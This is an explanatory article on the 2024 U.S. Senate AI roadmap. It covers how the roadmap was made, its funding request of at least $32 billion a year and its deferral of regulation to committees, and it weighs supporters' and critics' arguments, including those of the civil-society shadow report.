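# The 2024 Senate AI roadmap and the dispute over its approach

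## How the roadmap was made and what it says

*Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, usually called the Senate AI roadmap, is a 31-page set of AI policy recommendations that four U.S. senators published on 15 May 2024. The four were Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Democratic majority leader; Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico; and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. They called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group.

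In the roadmap, which is neither a bill nor a law, the senators asked Congress to raise federal spending on non-defense AI research and development to at least $32 billion a year, and they left it to the Senate's committees to write any regulation. Technology companies mostly welcomed the roadmap, while civil-society groups mostly objected that it promised public money but no rules that a regulator or court could enforce.

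### A year of briefings and forums

Schumer convened the group after ChatGPT had shown how well software could imitate human conversation, Jalonick (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*. This was unusual for a majority leader, whose job is mainly to manage the Senate's schedule. The first public move came on 13 April 2023, when Senate Democrats' *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence* described a framework for "a new regulatory regime" that Schumer had been circulating for months. The law firm Pillsbury told its clients that the proposal's four guardrails, labelled Who, Where, How and Protect, would require companies to review and test their AI programs before release and give users the results.

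By June the emphasis had moved from what the rules should say to how to develop them. In a speech at a Washington think tank (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*), Schumer argued that AI changed too fast, and had too little legislative history behind it, for committee hearings alone to suffice. He promised a series of "AI Insight Forums" with outside experts. Axios (2023) reported that committee chairs would still have to propose the legislation, and Nextgov's *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI* (2023) quoted Schumer calling the committees "the key drivers" of Congress's response. So the decision to leave drafting to the committees dates from June 2023 at the latest, nearly eleven months before the roadmap appeared.

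When Fortune (2023) covered the speech, the working group was just starting briefings to inform all 100 senators about AI. It held three that summer, the last of which was the first classified briefing for the whole Senate devoted only to AI. Nine closed-door Insight Forums followed between 13 September and 6 December 2023, with more than 150 experts in all. The four senators moderated the forums and invited all their colleagues. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Sam Altman came to the first, as did the presidents of the AFL-CIO union federation and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. Schumer said afterwards that everyone present raised a hand when asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI. Critics, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, questioned how open and inclusive the forums were.

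That show of hands settled very little, since a raised hand could mean support for anything from a research grant to a licensing regime. The working group's summaries of the later forums show more clearly where agreement stopped. Everyone at the second forum, on innovation, agreed on a specific schedule of federal research spending. At the eighth, on risk, participants "varied substantially" in how much they worried about catastrophic harm, and mostly agreed that more research was necessary. The senators then set out to write down areas of consensus, so the roadmap was likely to be more definite about spending than about regulation.

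### What the committees do

When a senator introduces a bill, it normally goes to the committee of jurisdiction, the one responsible for its subject, such as Judiciary for copyright or Banking for lenders. The committee may hold hearings on it. If the chair wants to proceed, the members meet for a markup, where they amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. Most bills never get that far. For those that do, the majority leader largely decides whether and when they reach the floor, where ending debate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes. The House must also pass the same text before the president can sign it.

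AI fits the Senate's committee system badly because it touches nearly every committee's jurisdiction and belongs to no single one. The working group said it existed for this reason and aimed to complement the committees. Ambrose (2024) reports in *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge* that Schumer described the aim at the 15 May press conference as "supplement, not supplant". Some committees were already acting on AI. On the same day, the Senate Rules Committee voted on three bills about AI in elections, one of which would have banned deceptive AI content meant to influence federal races.

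### The eight subject areas

The roadmap has one chapter for each forum after the first. The first and longest chapter, on innovation, contains nearly all the requests for money. The workforce chapter is mostly about training and retraining, with a request that committees consider easier immigration for highly skilled scientists and engineers. On elections, the senators encouraged committees and companies to advance watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that others can identify it. They also urged companies to put protections in place before the November 2024 vote, but proposed no penalty for companies that did not.

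"High-impact uses" is the chapter closest to ordinary regulation. The senators never defined the term, as *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) pointed out, though the matching forum had dealt with lending, health care, housing, education, immigration and criminal justice. They started from the premise that consumer-protection and civil-rights law already applies to AI. The difficulty is enforcing it. If a lender turns down an applicant on the advice of a model nobody can explain, a regulator may be unable to tell whether the lender discriminated. The senators wrote that such opacity "may be unacceptable" where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system operates. They asked committees to look for such gaps and, if they found any, to draft language "as needed" to give regulators access to the relevant information. If necessary, that language could also place case-by-case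 requirements, including testing, on high-risk uses.

The same chapter covers many narrower subjects, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material, deepfakes, self-driving vehicles, AI in medical products, and a possible ban on social scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour).

The senators went less far on liability, meaning who pays when an AI product causes harm. The forum on the subject had identified two obstacles. Some models are opaque, and most products involve one company that builds the model and another that deploys it, so each can blame the other. The roadmap asked committees to consider whether new standards, or clearer versions of existing ones, were needed to hold developers, deployers or end users accountable, and how to enforce them. It took no position on which of the three should pay.

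The roadmap's plainest endorsement of a broad new law was on privacy. The working group "supports a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" and said it should cover data minimization (collecting no more than a service needs), data security, consumer rights over data, consent and disclosure, and data brokers. But the senators did not say whether the law should override state privacy laws or whether individuals could sue under it, the two questions that had stalled earlier federal privacy bills.

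The chapter on safeguarding against AI risks is a page and a half long. Forum participants had proposed several ways to decide which systems deserve scrutiny, including by technical size, such as the amount of computation used in training, and by what people use the systems for. The senators preferred a "capabilities-based" regime, in which obligations would depend on what a system can do. Such a regime would target the danger directly, covering a small model that could help someone make a pathogen but not a large harmless one. Melissa Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, praised the choice to Frazier for this reason, but regretted that the senators had not asked Congress to clarify liability for models with dangerous biological abilities. Nobody can apply the regime without reliable tests, which the senators acknowledged by suggesting that committees explore "proxy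 metrics" where testing falls short. That would presumably bring technical size back in for a time. The senators also wanted the regime to protect proprietary information and leave room for innovation.

The roadmap discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, under national security rather than risk. The senators noted that experts don't agree on a definition of AGI or on the threshold for reaching it. They asked committees to define AGI better, estimate how likely it is and how large its risks would be, and develop "an appropriate policy framework" from that analysis. The phrase "doomsday scenarios" appears twice, in the introduction as one of the risks that led the four to form the group and in the summary of the eighth forum, but not in any recommendation. In the national security section, the senators also asked for a framework,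 similar to the rules for nuclear weapons information, for deciding when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it.

The remaining chapter covers transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright. Its most contested subject is the use of copyrighted work to train models. The senators asked committees to consider the policy issues this raises and to evaluate whether developers should have to disclose their training data.

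### Sorting the recommendations by their verbs

Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, sorted the recommendations into funding, new legislation and further study. This is a useful start, but their second group includes both a request to write a bill and a request to consider whether to write one. Sorting the recommendations by their verbs separates them more finely.

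| Wording in the roadmap | What a committee would have to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "passing", "supports" | Advance a named bill, or write a law with stated contents | The CREATE AI Act; a study of regulatory gaps in finance; a federal privacy law |
| "develop legislation" | Draft a bill, with most of its contents left open | AI-generated child sexual abuse material; AI standards for critical infrastructure; research on managing risks |
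| "consider legislation" | Discuss whether to draft one | A ban on social scoring; protection of children in product design; transparency about AI in medical products |
| "consider whether there is a need", "explore", "review", "investigate" | Study the question | Liability; use of a person's voice or likeness; explainability requirements; open versus closed models |

The senators cited six bills by number. The CREATE AI Act (S. 2714) would authorize the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme that would give researchers shared computing power and data. The senators cited S. 4178 and S. 4236 as models for prize competitions. S. 2330 would let small businesses spend certain federally backed loans on software, and S. 2138 would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure the effects of automation on jobs. The cited section of S. 3050 would require the study of financial regulation.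 None of the provisions, as the senators described them, would place a duty on companies that build AI.

The scale is rough because a verb's strength doesn't always match how specific the request is. "Consider legislation to ban the use of AI for social scoring" names a definite outcome despite its weak verb, while the more strongly worded request to "develop legislation" on public-private partnerships has hardly any content. The four senators also couldn't give orders to committees, whatever wording they used. But they chose firm language for some subjects and not for others, and the tentative language is concentrated on liability, disclosure and the testing of models. In *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, the International Association of Privacy Professionals likewise found only "minimal calls for explicit guardrails".

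Testing before release shows how the deferral works in practice. The roadmap asks committees to develop a framework specifying "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation of AI models". It does not call for a rule that developers must evaluate powerful models for dangerous abilities before putting them on the market, or ask committees to draft one. A committee following this advice would first write the framework, then judge whether any existing or expected model met its conditions, and only then begin on a bill, which would still face markup, the Senate floor and the House. In the meantime, the senators encouraged companies to test in detail and to hold back systems that "cannot meet industry standards", which leaves the standard to the industry. The one exception is AI that the federal government itself buys, for which they wrote that the government "must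 ensure appropriate testing and evaluation".

This is a clear retreat from the guardrails of April 2023. According to Pillsbury, Schumer's first proposal would have required AI programs to be tested before release. Thirteen months later, four senators from two parties agreed to ask when such a requirement might be justified. There is a reasonable argument for the later position, since the science of evaluating models was young in 2024 and a badly written rule could have locked in poor tests. But the roadmap set no deadline for the framework and named no committee to write it.

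### Where the $32 billion came from

The roadmap's one large number, $32 billion a year, came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which was chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and published its final report in 2021. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), a chapter of the report's plan of action, explains the figure. Federal agencies had spent about $1 billion on non-defense AI research and development in fiscal 2020, and the commission wanted Congress to double that sum every year. Five doublings bring it to $32 billion.

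The commission's schedule is slightly slower than that description. Doubling every year from fiscal 2020 would reach $32 billion in fiscal 2025. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* has $2 billion in fiscal 2022 and doubles the amount each year to reach $32 billion in fiscal 2026, so the first doubling takes two years. A note under the table calls all its figures "initial estimates". The $32 billion therefore came from a rate of growth rather than from the costs of particular projects. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt also chairs, later defended the figure as a strategic spending goal that mirrors what the government spends on biomedical research (SCSP, 2024).

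Actual spending fell behind the commission's schedule. NITRD, the federal programme that tallies agencies' computing research, counted $2.9 billion in fiscal 2022, above the commission's $2 billion, but spending then levelled off. When the roadmap came out, the available figure for fiscal 2023 was also $2.9 billion. Of that, $1.8 billion was "core" AI, meaning work whose main purpose is AI, and the rest was AI research inside projects on robotics, data and other subjects. NITRD later revised the 2023 total to $3.1 billion and put 2024 at $3.0 billion, compared with $8 billion in the schedule. These totals slightly overstate civilian research because the contributing agencies include parts of the Defense Department. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* ranks DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, second among funders of core AI in the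 2025 figures.

To reach the target, Congress would have had to multiply spending by roughly eleven. Congress funds programmes in two steps. It passes an authorization, which permits a programme and often caps its budget, and then an appropriation, a separate law that provides the money, usually one year at a time. It often authorizes far more than it appropriates. The senators wanted both for NAIRR, which needed a law to establish it and money to run it. They also asked for money to fill accounts that Congress had authorized but never fully funded under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law on semiconductors and research.

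Because spending caps limited the regular budget for fiscal 2024 and 2025, the roadmap requested emergency appropriations to "fill the gap" while the regular budget caught up. Money that Congress designates as emergency spending does not count against the caps. Schumer had helped design similar funding for semiconductors in 2022. When asked about this request, he said, "We do believe it's emergency funding", and added that the group would work out the best way to get it done.

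Most of the intended uses are research: a programme across the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and other agencies, work on the design of AI chips, the prize competitions, and testing facilities at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including its new AI Safety Institute. But the list also includes repairs to NIST's buildings, cybersecurity grants for local election offices, computer systems for the bureau that enforces export controls, and the modernization of government services. The commission had asked for $32 billion for research and development, whereas the senators proposed the same sum for "AI innovation", which covered a wider set of uses. The list gives no amount for any item, so a reader cannot tell whether the AI Safety Institute would have received millions or billions.

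Several press reports got the total wrong. The roadmap gives it as "at least $32 billion per year", but Jalonick, whose story many outlets carried, reported at least $32 billion "over the next three years". The error may come from the appendix, where the summary of the second forum repeats the commission's figures for fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026. Those figures add up to $56 billion, so $32 billion is not the three-year total there either.

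Defense spending was to be added to the non-defense total. The roadmap lists military priorities, from DARPA research to defenses against AI-assisted biological weapons, again without amounts. At the press conference, Schumer said to expect a large defense expenditure, "probably about as large as the non-defense", which would have brought the total to about $64 billion a year. His defense estimate was well above the commission's request for defense AI research to reach $8 billion a year by 2025, which AIP reported when the commission's report came out.

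## The case for leaving legislation to the committees

Schumer defended the roadmap's approach at the 15 May press conference and in a floor speech the same day, whose text is in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*. He began by saying that senators had "a long track record and lots of expertise" in areas like health or defense, but that AI was new to them, changed every week and affected almost every part of society. He said they should act with urgency, because the gap between technology and law would keep growing, and with humility, because Congress had never dealt with anything like it.

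Schumer told the Senate that "it's the committees that do the legislating", though these premises might seem to favor a central group of specialists, which is roughly what the four senators had been for a year. Young gave a fuller reason in a July 2024 interview, ChinaTalk's *Sen. Young on Tech Legislation (AI, Chips, Chevron, Civil Service)*. He expected the main work to be adapting existing laws on subjects such as privacy and consumer protection, and said the committees of jurisdiction should handle any legislative fixes, as they always had. Rounds likewise looked forward to colleagues using "their policy expertise in each committee", according to Ripon Advance's *Young, Rounds release AI policy roadmap*. On this view, the Banking Committee needs to understand lending law to fix it, but doesn't need a deep understanding of neural networks.

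The case for leaving legislation to the committees is good for uses of AI that fall within one field. It is weaker for general-purpose models, since the same model can draft a loan refusal, advise a doctor and write malicious software, and no committee has expertise in all of these. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group asked committees to collaborate "closely and frequently" and to agree on shared definitions of key terms, but named nobody to settle their disagreements.

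Schumer's claim that committees have always done the legislating also needs qualifying. He and Young wrote the Endless Frontier Act, which became the science portion of the CHIPS and Science Act. Party leaders can draft large technology bills when they agree on what should be in them.

Besides leaving the drafting to committees, the senators decided against combining the committees' work into one large bill. In January 2024 Young said the Senate would produce several AI bills instead of one, which The Washington Times (2024) described as a shift from Schumer's first plan. In May Schumer told reporters that if some areas were ready earlier than others, "they should go forward", and election bills were the top priority, according to Axios' *Bipartisan Senate group releases sweeping AI report* (2024). House lawmakers said they wanted separate bills too. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) told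 clients that the group hoped for several "base hits" that year, meaning narrow bills that became law.

### Sixty votes

Schumer said at the press conference that anything Congress accomplished on AI "has to be bipartisan", according to FedScoop's *Government AI funding among priorities in Senate working group roadmap*. The Senate's rules nearly require this. Debate there has no general time limit, so opponents can block a final vote on a bill by refusing to let debate end. Most bills therefore need 60 votes to overcome this tactic, called the filibuster. Democrats and their independent allies held 51 seats in May 2024, so an AI bill needed at least nine Republican votes even if all 51 supported it. Some tax and spending bills can pass with a simple majority under a special budget procedure, but rules for how companies test or sell AI would almost certainly not qualify. Republicans also controlled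 the House, where Speaker Mike Johnson had recently accused the Biden administration of trying to regulate AI too closely.

The need for Republican votes helps explain the roadmap's tentative language. "Where vagueness was required to come to an agreement, we embrace vagueness," Young told reporters, according to *Senators unveil plan for AI regulation, as companies race ahead*, a Washington Post story reposted by Digital Arizona News. Reggie Babin, formerly Schumer's chief counsel, said in the same story that the aim was to satisfy the "80 percent of stakeholders in the middle". Tony Samp, the working group's founding director, said that people who expected a comprehensive law were ignoring political realities. Both had since joined law firms and lobbied for clients, including Adobe (Babin) and OpenAI (Samp), so they had professional reasons to speak well of the process.

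A partisan bill would not have had the votes to pass, but the working group's two Democrats and two Republicans could have introduced a bipartisan one without waiting for a committee. The most likely reason they didn't is that they could not agree on its contents. The roadmap's vague wording left that disagreement to the committees, which would find it harder to avoid. In June 2024 the Supreme Court overturned the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. Young, who supported the ruling, said two weeks later that Congress could no longer "pass vague laws" and leave agencies to work out the rest.

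### Two kinds of innovation

Schumer called innovation the group's "north star", which invited the charge that safety came second. He answered that innovation has two parts. "Transformational innovation" is the great good AI might do, such as curing cancer or giving everyone on Earth a personal teacher. "Sustainable innovation" means devising guardrails that limit the damage, and his examples concerned displaced workers, biased systems and artists' intellectual property. He compared AI to globalization, which he said had probably lifted a billion people out of poverty while "no one paid attention to those who are hurt". Miller and colleagues reported that he had made a more practical version of the argument earlier that month, saying that innovation at the expense of civil rights or economic security would "limit AI's potential".

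On this account, guardrails are part of innovation rather than an obstacle to it. That answers the charge that the senators forgot about harm, since the roadmap mentions all of Schumer's examples, but it doesn't explain why the money should come first. Schumer told the New York Times that regulating was very hard because AI was changing too quickly, and that "We didn't want to rush this." Lazzaro (2024) pointed out in *Senate AI group punts on regulation* that the same senators wanted $32 billion a year "as soon as possible".

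One possible defense of treating research funding and regulation differently is that a badly chosen grant wastes one year's money, while a badly written statute can last for decades because repealing it, like passing it, usually takes 60 Senate votes. But this is at least as good an argument for rules that expire or that an agency can revise as it is for having no rules yet.

### What supporters valued

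Most supporters praised what the roadmap would fund or what it left out, and few said much about committees. TechNet, an association of technology executives whose member companies include OpenAI, Google and Meta, welcomed money for the AI Safety Institute, NAIRR, regional technology hubs and the refitting of NIST's laboratories, as well as guardrails against misleading AI content in election campaigns. It had already campaigned for the bill to authorize NAIRR. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, Richards (2024) matched the recommendations to the Chamber's earlier requests, including NAIRR, full funding of the CHIPS and Science Act, more visas for skilled workers, and a search for gaps in existing law. The Chamber complained that the roadmap lacked a coherent international strategy and didn't explain how the government would get the expertise it needed.

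The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank that promotes cross-party agreement, thought the senators had carefully balanced AI's benefits and dangers. Its statement, *BPC Applauds the Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy in the U.S. Senate*, put most weight on funding NIST and asked Congress to keep AI money separate from the general computing budget, so that cybersecurity upgrades would remain a separate priority. The Center also valued the breadth of the consultation as protection against "knee-jerk policies". *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who had attended the first forum, commended the roadmap and said the company would "help bring this roadmap to life".

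Other supporters welcomed what the roadmap left out. Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was glad to see no "scaremongering" and no proposal for a single federal agency to regulate AI. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, thought the roadmap would help the United States avoid the mistakes of the European Union, whose AI Act bans some uses of AI and places heavy requirements on those it classes as high-risk. Omaar argued that Congress could meet many concerns with guidelines or incentives instead, and cited a House-passed bill to support privacy-protecting technologies. Omaar was predicting the AI Act's effects, though, since it had not yet come into force in May 2024.

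The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, was unusual in defending the process itself. Its post *Charting a Bipartisan Course* (2024) praised the senators for avoiding research pauses and complex licensing, and for returning most decisions to committees with "sector-specific expertise".

Some companies did want binding rules. BSA (2024), the trade association for business software makers such as Microsoft and Oracle, backed a risk-based approach and a nationwide privacy law. It argued that national laws were the best way to build trust in AI, "especially as US states begin to act". According to Fung's *Chuck Schumer and bipartisan group of senators unveil plan to control AI*, Adobe's general counsel, Dana Rao, asked for a national right against impersonation to protect artists from AI copies of themselves. Concern about differing state laws continued into 2026, when two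 House members released a draft federal framework that would override state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*.

### Critics who wanted less

Matt Mittelsteadt, a research fellow at George Mason University's free-market Mercatus Center, liked much of the roadmap, including its plans to train workers, clarify existing rules and measure AI's economic effects. But he told Miller and Hendrix that other provisions addressed "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks". He objected to new powers over AI exports and to the possibility of classifying powerful models the way the government classifies nuclear secrets.

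The export proposal that Mittelsteadt objected to was tentative. The senators asked committees to investigate whether new powers were needed and to develop a framework for deciding "when, or if" controls should apply to powerful AI systems. His worry about classification has a firmer basis. The senators asked when, but not whether, a system would be dangerous enough in an adversary's hands to be classified, and they offered the Energy Department's handling of "Restricted Data" as a model. Under that regime, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private researcher produces it. If Congress copied the regime closely, a company could build an AI model and then not be free to sell it.

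The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which campaigns against government spending, published *The Good, The Bad, and the Unanswered in Sen. Schumer's AI Roadmap* (Londoño, 2024). Londoño praised the senators for mostly avoiding arguments about existential risk, the kind of thinking that Mittelsteadt believed had shaped some of their proposals. Londoño also approved of applying existing law first, with AI-specific legislation as a last resort, but objected to the spending, calling it industrial policy. Most of the items seemed to Londoño a poor use of taxpayers' money, except for modernizing government systems, which might save money later. Londoño preferred to let companies immediately deduct the full cost of their research from their taxes.

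Young answered this kind of objection in the ChinaTalk interview. He argued that basic research is a public good and that even Milton Friedman, the free-market economist, had accepted government spending on it. He conceded that senators needed "more clarity" about what the money would buy.

Londoño said the roadmap left questions unanswered about liability, jobs and the government's own use of AI. On liability, the roadmap didn't say whether Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, would protect AI companies. On jobs, Londoño feared that the ambiguous promise to leave no worker behind would lead to onerous regulation. The roadmap's vagueness helped the four senators agree, but it also worried people who wanted fewer rules. The complaint about government use is overstated, because the roadmap did call for training federal employees and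 for testing the AI that agencies buy.

### Whether the committees needed the group

Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, took part in the second forum. She thought it was good that committees had begun work on AI, but told Miller and Hendrix that the work was "slow and diffuse". She said the real test was whether the four senators would now lead and help deliver the guardrails.

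At the press conference, Schumer rejected the charge of slowness. "We're not deferring or delaying," he said, according to The Hill, and he expected "a good number" of committees to produce bills that could pass by the end of the year. He then convened the committee chairs and urged them to send bills to the full Senate, as described in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*. Two months after the roadmap's release, he cited markups in the Commerce and Homeland Security committees as progress. In Nover's *Chuck Schumer's light-touch plan for AI*, Danny Hague of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology added that time was limited and that regulatory agencies and the committees overseeing them were already in place to act quickly.

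The harder problem is that the work is split among many bills. Each bill needs its own markup and time on the Senate floor, which was scarce before the November election. Senators often get around this by attaching a measure to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the yearly defense bill. But Steptoe's *Sen. Schumer and Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group Unveil AI Roadmap* predicted that members would keep AI provisions "of major consequence" out of such bills for fear of sinking the bills. Passing bills separately also removes a bargaining tool. In a package, senators who want research money may have to accept some rules to get it. When each bill moves as soon as it is ready, bills that few people oppose go first, and nobody has to vote for a disputed rule to get the money.

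A package has the opposite weakness, since one disputed part can defeat the whole, and that may well have been the more likely outcome in 2024. Rumman Chowdhury, a State Department science envoy who had briefed the working group, criticized several omissions from the roadmap but doubted that the group could have advanced specific legislation in an election year, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI 'road map' potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024).

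Jon Lieber of Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, doubted that the Senate group should have existed. "This process should have been handled by a senate committee," he told Nover. If committees were going to write the bills anyway, the year of work led by Schumer's office looks redundant.

One answer is the case Schumer made for the forums in June 2023, when he said in remarks transcribed by Rev (2023) that Congress was "just starting from scratch" on AI. No single committee could claim the subject, so the majority leader was a natural person to convene the Senate. More than 70 senators attended at least one forum, far more than sit on any committee. Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had its own complaints about the roadmap, also valued the forums for educating senators, because lawmakers who lack basic knowledge make policy mistakes.

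These replies are a better defense of the forums than of the roadmap. The Rules Committee already had its election bills, so it didn't need a list of subjects. The roadmap gave committees without bills such a list, but little help choosing between competing policies. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, a national security consultancy, told the Washington Post that after nearly a year of briefings, members were eager for "crisp legislative blueprints". The four senators had spent that year questioning experts and negotiating across party lines, so they were well placed to write some.

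## The case that the roadmap offered money without rules

Within days, most civil-society groups also said the four senators should have produced something more definite. Beyond that, many objected to the closed forums, the lack of conditions on the $32 billion, or how little the roadmap would do about catastrophic risk.

### No enforceable law

AI Now, a research institute that studies the power of technology companies, gave one of the harshest accounts. Its co-executive directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, wrote that the Insight Forums "functioned as a stalling tactic" when regulation was urgently needed. They wanted companies to have to show that products are safe before releasing them. In the United States, companies can sell most software without first showing that it is safe, and a regulator or an injured customer has to prove harm afterwards.

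The delay is easy to document. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reports that in late November 2023 Schumer told reporters legislation would take "months, not days, not years". Nearly six months later the working group published recommendations. After Schumer met with the committee chairs, Nasser Eledroos of the racial-justice group Color Of Change asked why that meeting couldn't have happened after the first forum, in an interview for *Reading the "Shadow Report" on US AI Policy* (Hendrix, 2024). But the forums didn't stop committees from working. Miller lists three Senate hearings on AI in the week of the first forum. AI Now's statement also gives no evidence that Schumer wanted the delay, though the phrase "functioned as" doesn't strictly require that he did.

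The consumer group Public Citizen was milder. In its *Senate AI Roadmap Identifies Critical Threats. Now, Congress Must Act*, the group's president, Robert Weissman, said the senators had done a good job of highlighting key issues but, with few exceptions, hadn't endorsed specific solutions. He called the choice between innovation and regulation "a false dichotomy", arguing that regulation leads to smarter and safer innovation. He credited the senators with understanding this, so he differed with Schumer only over whether the roadmap had acted on it. Public Citizen's *Five Leading Consumer, Workers' Rights and Tech Groups Call for Comprehensive Guardrails* describes an undated letter in which the group and four others asked Schumer and Rounds to put enforceable guidelines, worker protections and civil-rights protections into a package of AI bills.

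Civil-rights groups gave the most concrete examples of what was missing. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told Miller and Hendrix that tenant-screening software wrongly attaches criminal or eviction records to people with similar names, and that these errors harm Black and Latino people most. Venzke wanted the law to require notice when AI helps make a decision about someone, audits for discrimination, a human alternative, and the shutdown of systems that nobody can fix. He complained that the roadmap "merely" acknowledged that "some have concerns" about disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral system harms one group more than another. This was slightly unfair, since the senators also wrote that AI should not violate antidiscrimination law and asked committees to explore how it affects different groups. But Venzke's point was that researchers had already documented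 those effects.

Maya Wiley, the president of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, called the roadmap "a first small step" and welcomed its support for data minimization. But she told Roll Call that it focused "almost solely" on investment that would bolster Big Tech. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law compared the roadmap to a treadmill. Senators already had a model bill available from his organization, the Online Civil Rights Act, which would ban algorithmic discrimination, require testing before and after deployment, and give people a right to an explanation.

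Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted only three uses of "bias" in the roadmap, two of them in the appendix, compared with 28 of "innovation". Both counts are right if "biased" is included, since the two uses in the appendix are of that word, in a single sentence. About half of the uses of "innovation" are also in the appendix, and several are in the names of organizations such as the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. Word counts also miss passages that address bias in other words. For example, the roadmap's firmest request on the subject was for legislation to ensure that financial companies use "accurate and representative data" in their models.

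Rumman Chowdhury, the science envoy who doubted that specific legislation could advance in an election year, gave Roll Call a short reply to these criticisms: "It's not regulation, it's not legislation, it's a guidance document". Chowdhury added that most of the senators it was meant for would soon face re-election, though only about a third of Senate seats were up in 2024.

Her reply addresses the complaint that the roadmap bound nobody, which no such document could have done, but it doesn't explain why the guidance contained so few rules. The senators cited six bills by number and could have added one of the election bills that the Rules Committee was voting on that day. Alondra Nelson, who had led the writing of the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Miller and Hendrix that the roadmap "starts where many attempts at landmark legislation end", already "whittled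 down by compromise". In her view, committees would then bargain down from a weak opening position. On the other hand, if two Republicans who had spent a year on the subject would not sign anything stronger, their colleagues on the committees were unlikely to vote for it.

### The shadow report

On 20 May 2024, five days after the roadmap came out, its critics released an alternative, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), which they called a shadow report. Friends of the Earth wrote it with 12 other groups, including AI Now, Color Of Change, the Open Markets Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). EPIC (2024) said that it and 52 other organizations and advocates backed the report.

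The coalition thought it "futile" to analyze the roadmap in depth. Instead it listed 206 books, papers, news investigations and other resources, many of them older than ChatGPT, under eleven subject areas. West told Hendrix that this was the evidence Congress "could have run with from day one", a direct answer to Schumer's claim that Congress was starting from scratch. The table compares the coalition's main request in each area with the closest item in the roadmap.

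| Subject area | What the coalition asked for | Closest recommendation in the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Racial justice | Action against bias, and power for affected communities over whether AI is used | Explore how AI affects different groups |
| Immigration | Suspension of AI in policing and enforcement until it meets safeguards | None on enforcement; consider easier immigration for skilled workers |
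| Accountability | Testing before and after release, with the burden on vendors and public authorities | A framework for when testing might be required |
| Labor | A deciding role for workers, and access to data that employers collect on them | Consultation and retraining |
| Privacy and surveillance | Binding data minimization | A federal privacy law that addresses data minimization |
| Competition | Stricter merger control, and separation of cloud computing from AI businesses | Help for startups; a study of laws that affect competition |
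| Consumers | Protection from biased, deceptive or unsafe products | Apply existing law; consider liability standards |
| Democracy | Protection of public participation and public services from corporate control | Watermarks on election content; testing of AI that the government buys |
| Industrial policy | Public money that serves the public rather than industry | At least $32 billion a year |
| Poverty | Protection of opportunities for low-income people, including disabled people and those who speak other languages | Nothing specific |
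| Climate change | Limits on AI's energy use and on climate disinformation | Surveys of data centers' energy use; mitigation of rising demand |

The coalition overstated its case when it wrote that the environment and concentrated corporate power were "entirely left out of the conversation". The senators did address energy demand, although they cited energy costs and competition with China rather than the climate. But they said nothing about immigration enforcement or disability.

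The bibliography is good evidence that researchers had studied these harms for years, but it would have been less useful to someone drafting a bill because most entries describe problems rather than propose legal text. The coalition's requests also vary widely in ambition. Data minimization already had support from both parties, whereas a call to "dismantle monopolistic tech conglomerates" had no prospect of 60 votes. Unlike the coalition, which could ask for whatever it thought right, the four senators had to agree with one another.

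### Who was in the room

The shadow report also accused the senators of running an "industry-driven process". Its main evidence was that 41% of participants in the nine forums had ties to the tech industry, a figure it linked to Miller's tracker. But Miller gave no such figure for all nine forums. After the sixth, the tracker classified 44 of 108 attendees (41%) as industry. The coalition apparently applied that share to all nine forums and changed "industry" to "tech industry".

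In the roadmap's appendix, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group named every participant, so the shares can be recounted. The list has 174 places, filled by 169 people because five attended twice. About 58 places, or 33%, went to technology companies or technology investors. Adding other companies and trade associations, such as Mastercard and the Motion Picture Association, brings the total to about 76, or 44%. Some classifications are matters of judgment, such as Eric Schmidt's, since he is listed as the chair of a think tank and not as a former chief executive of Google. But on any reasonable count, 41% is close for business as a whole and too high for technology alone.

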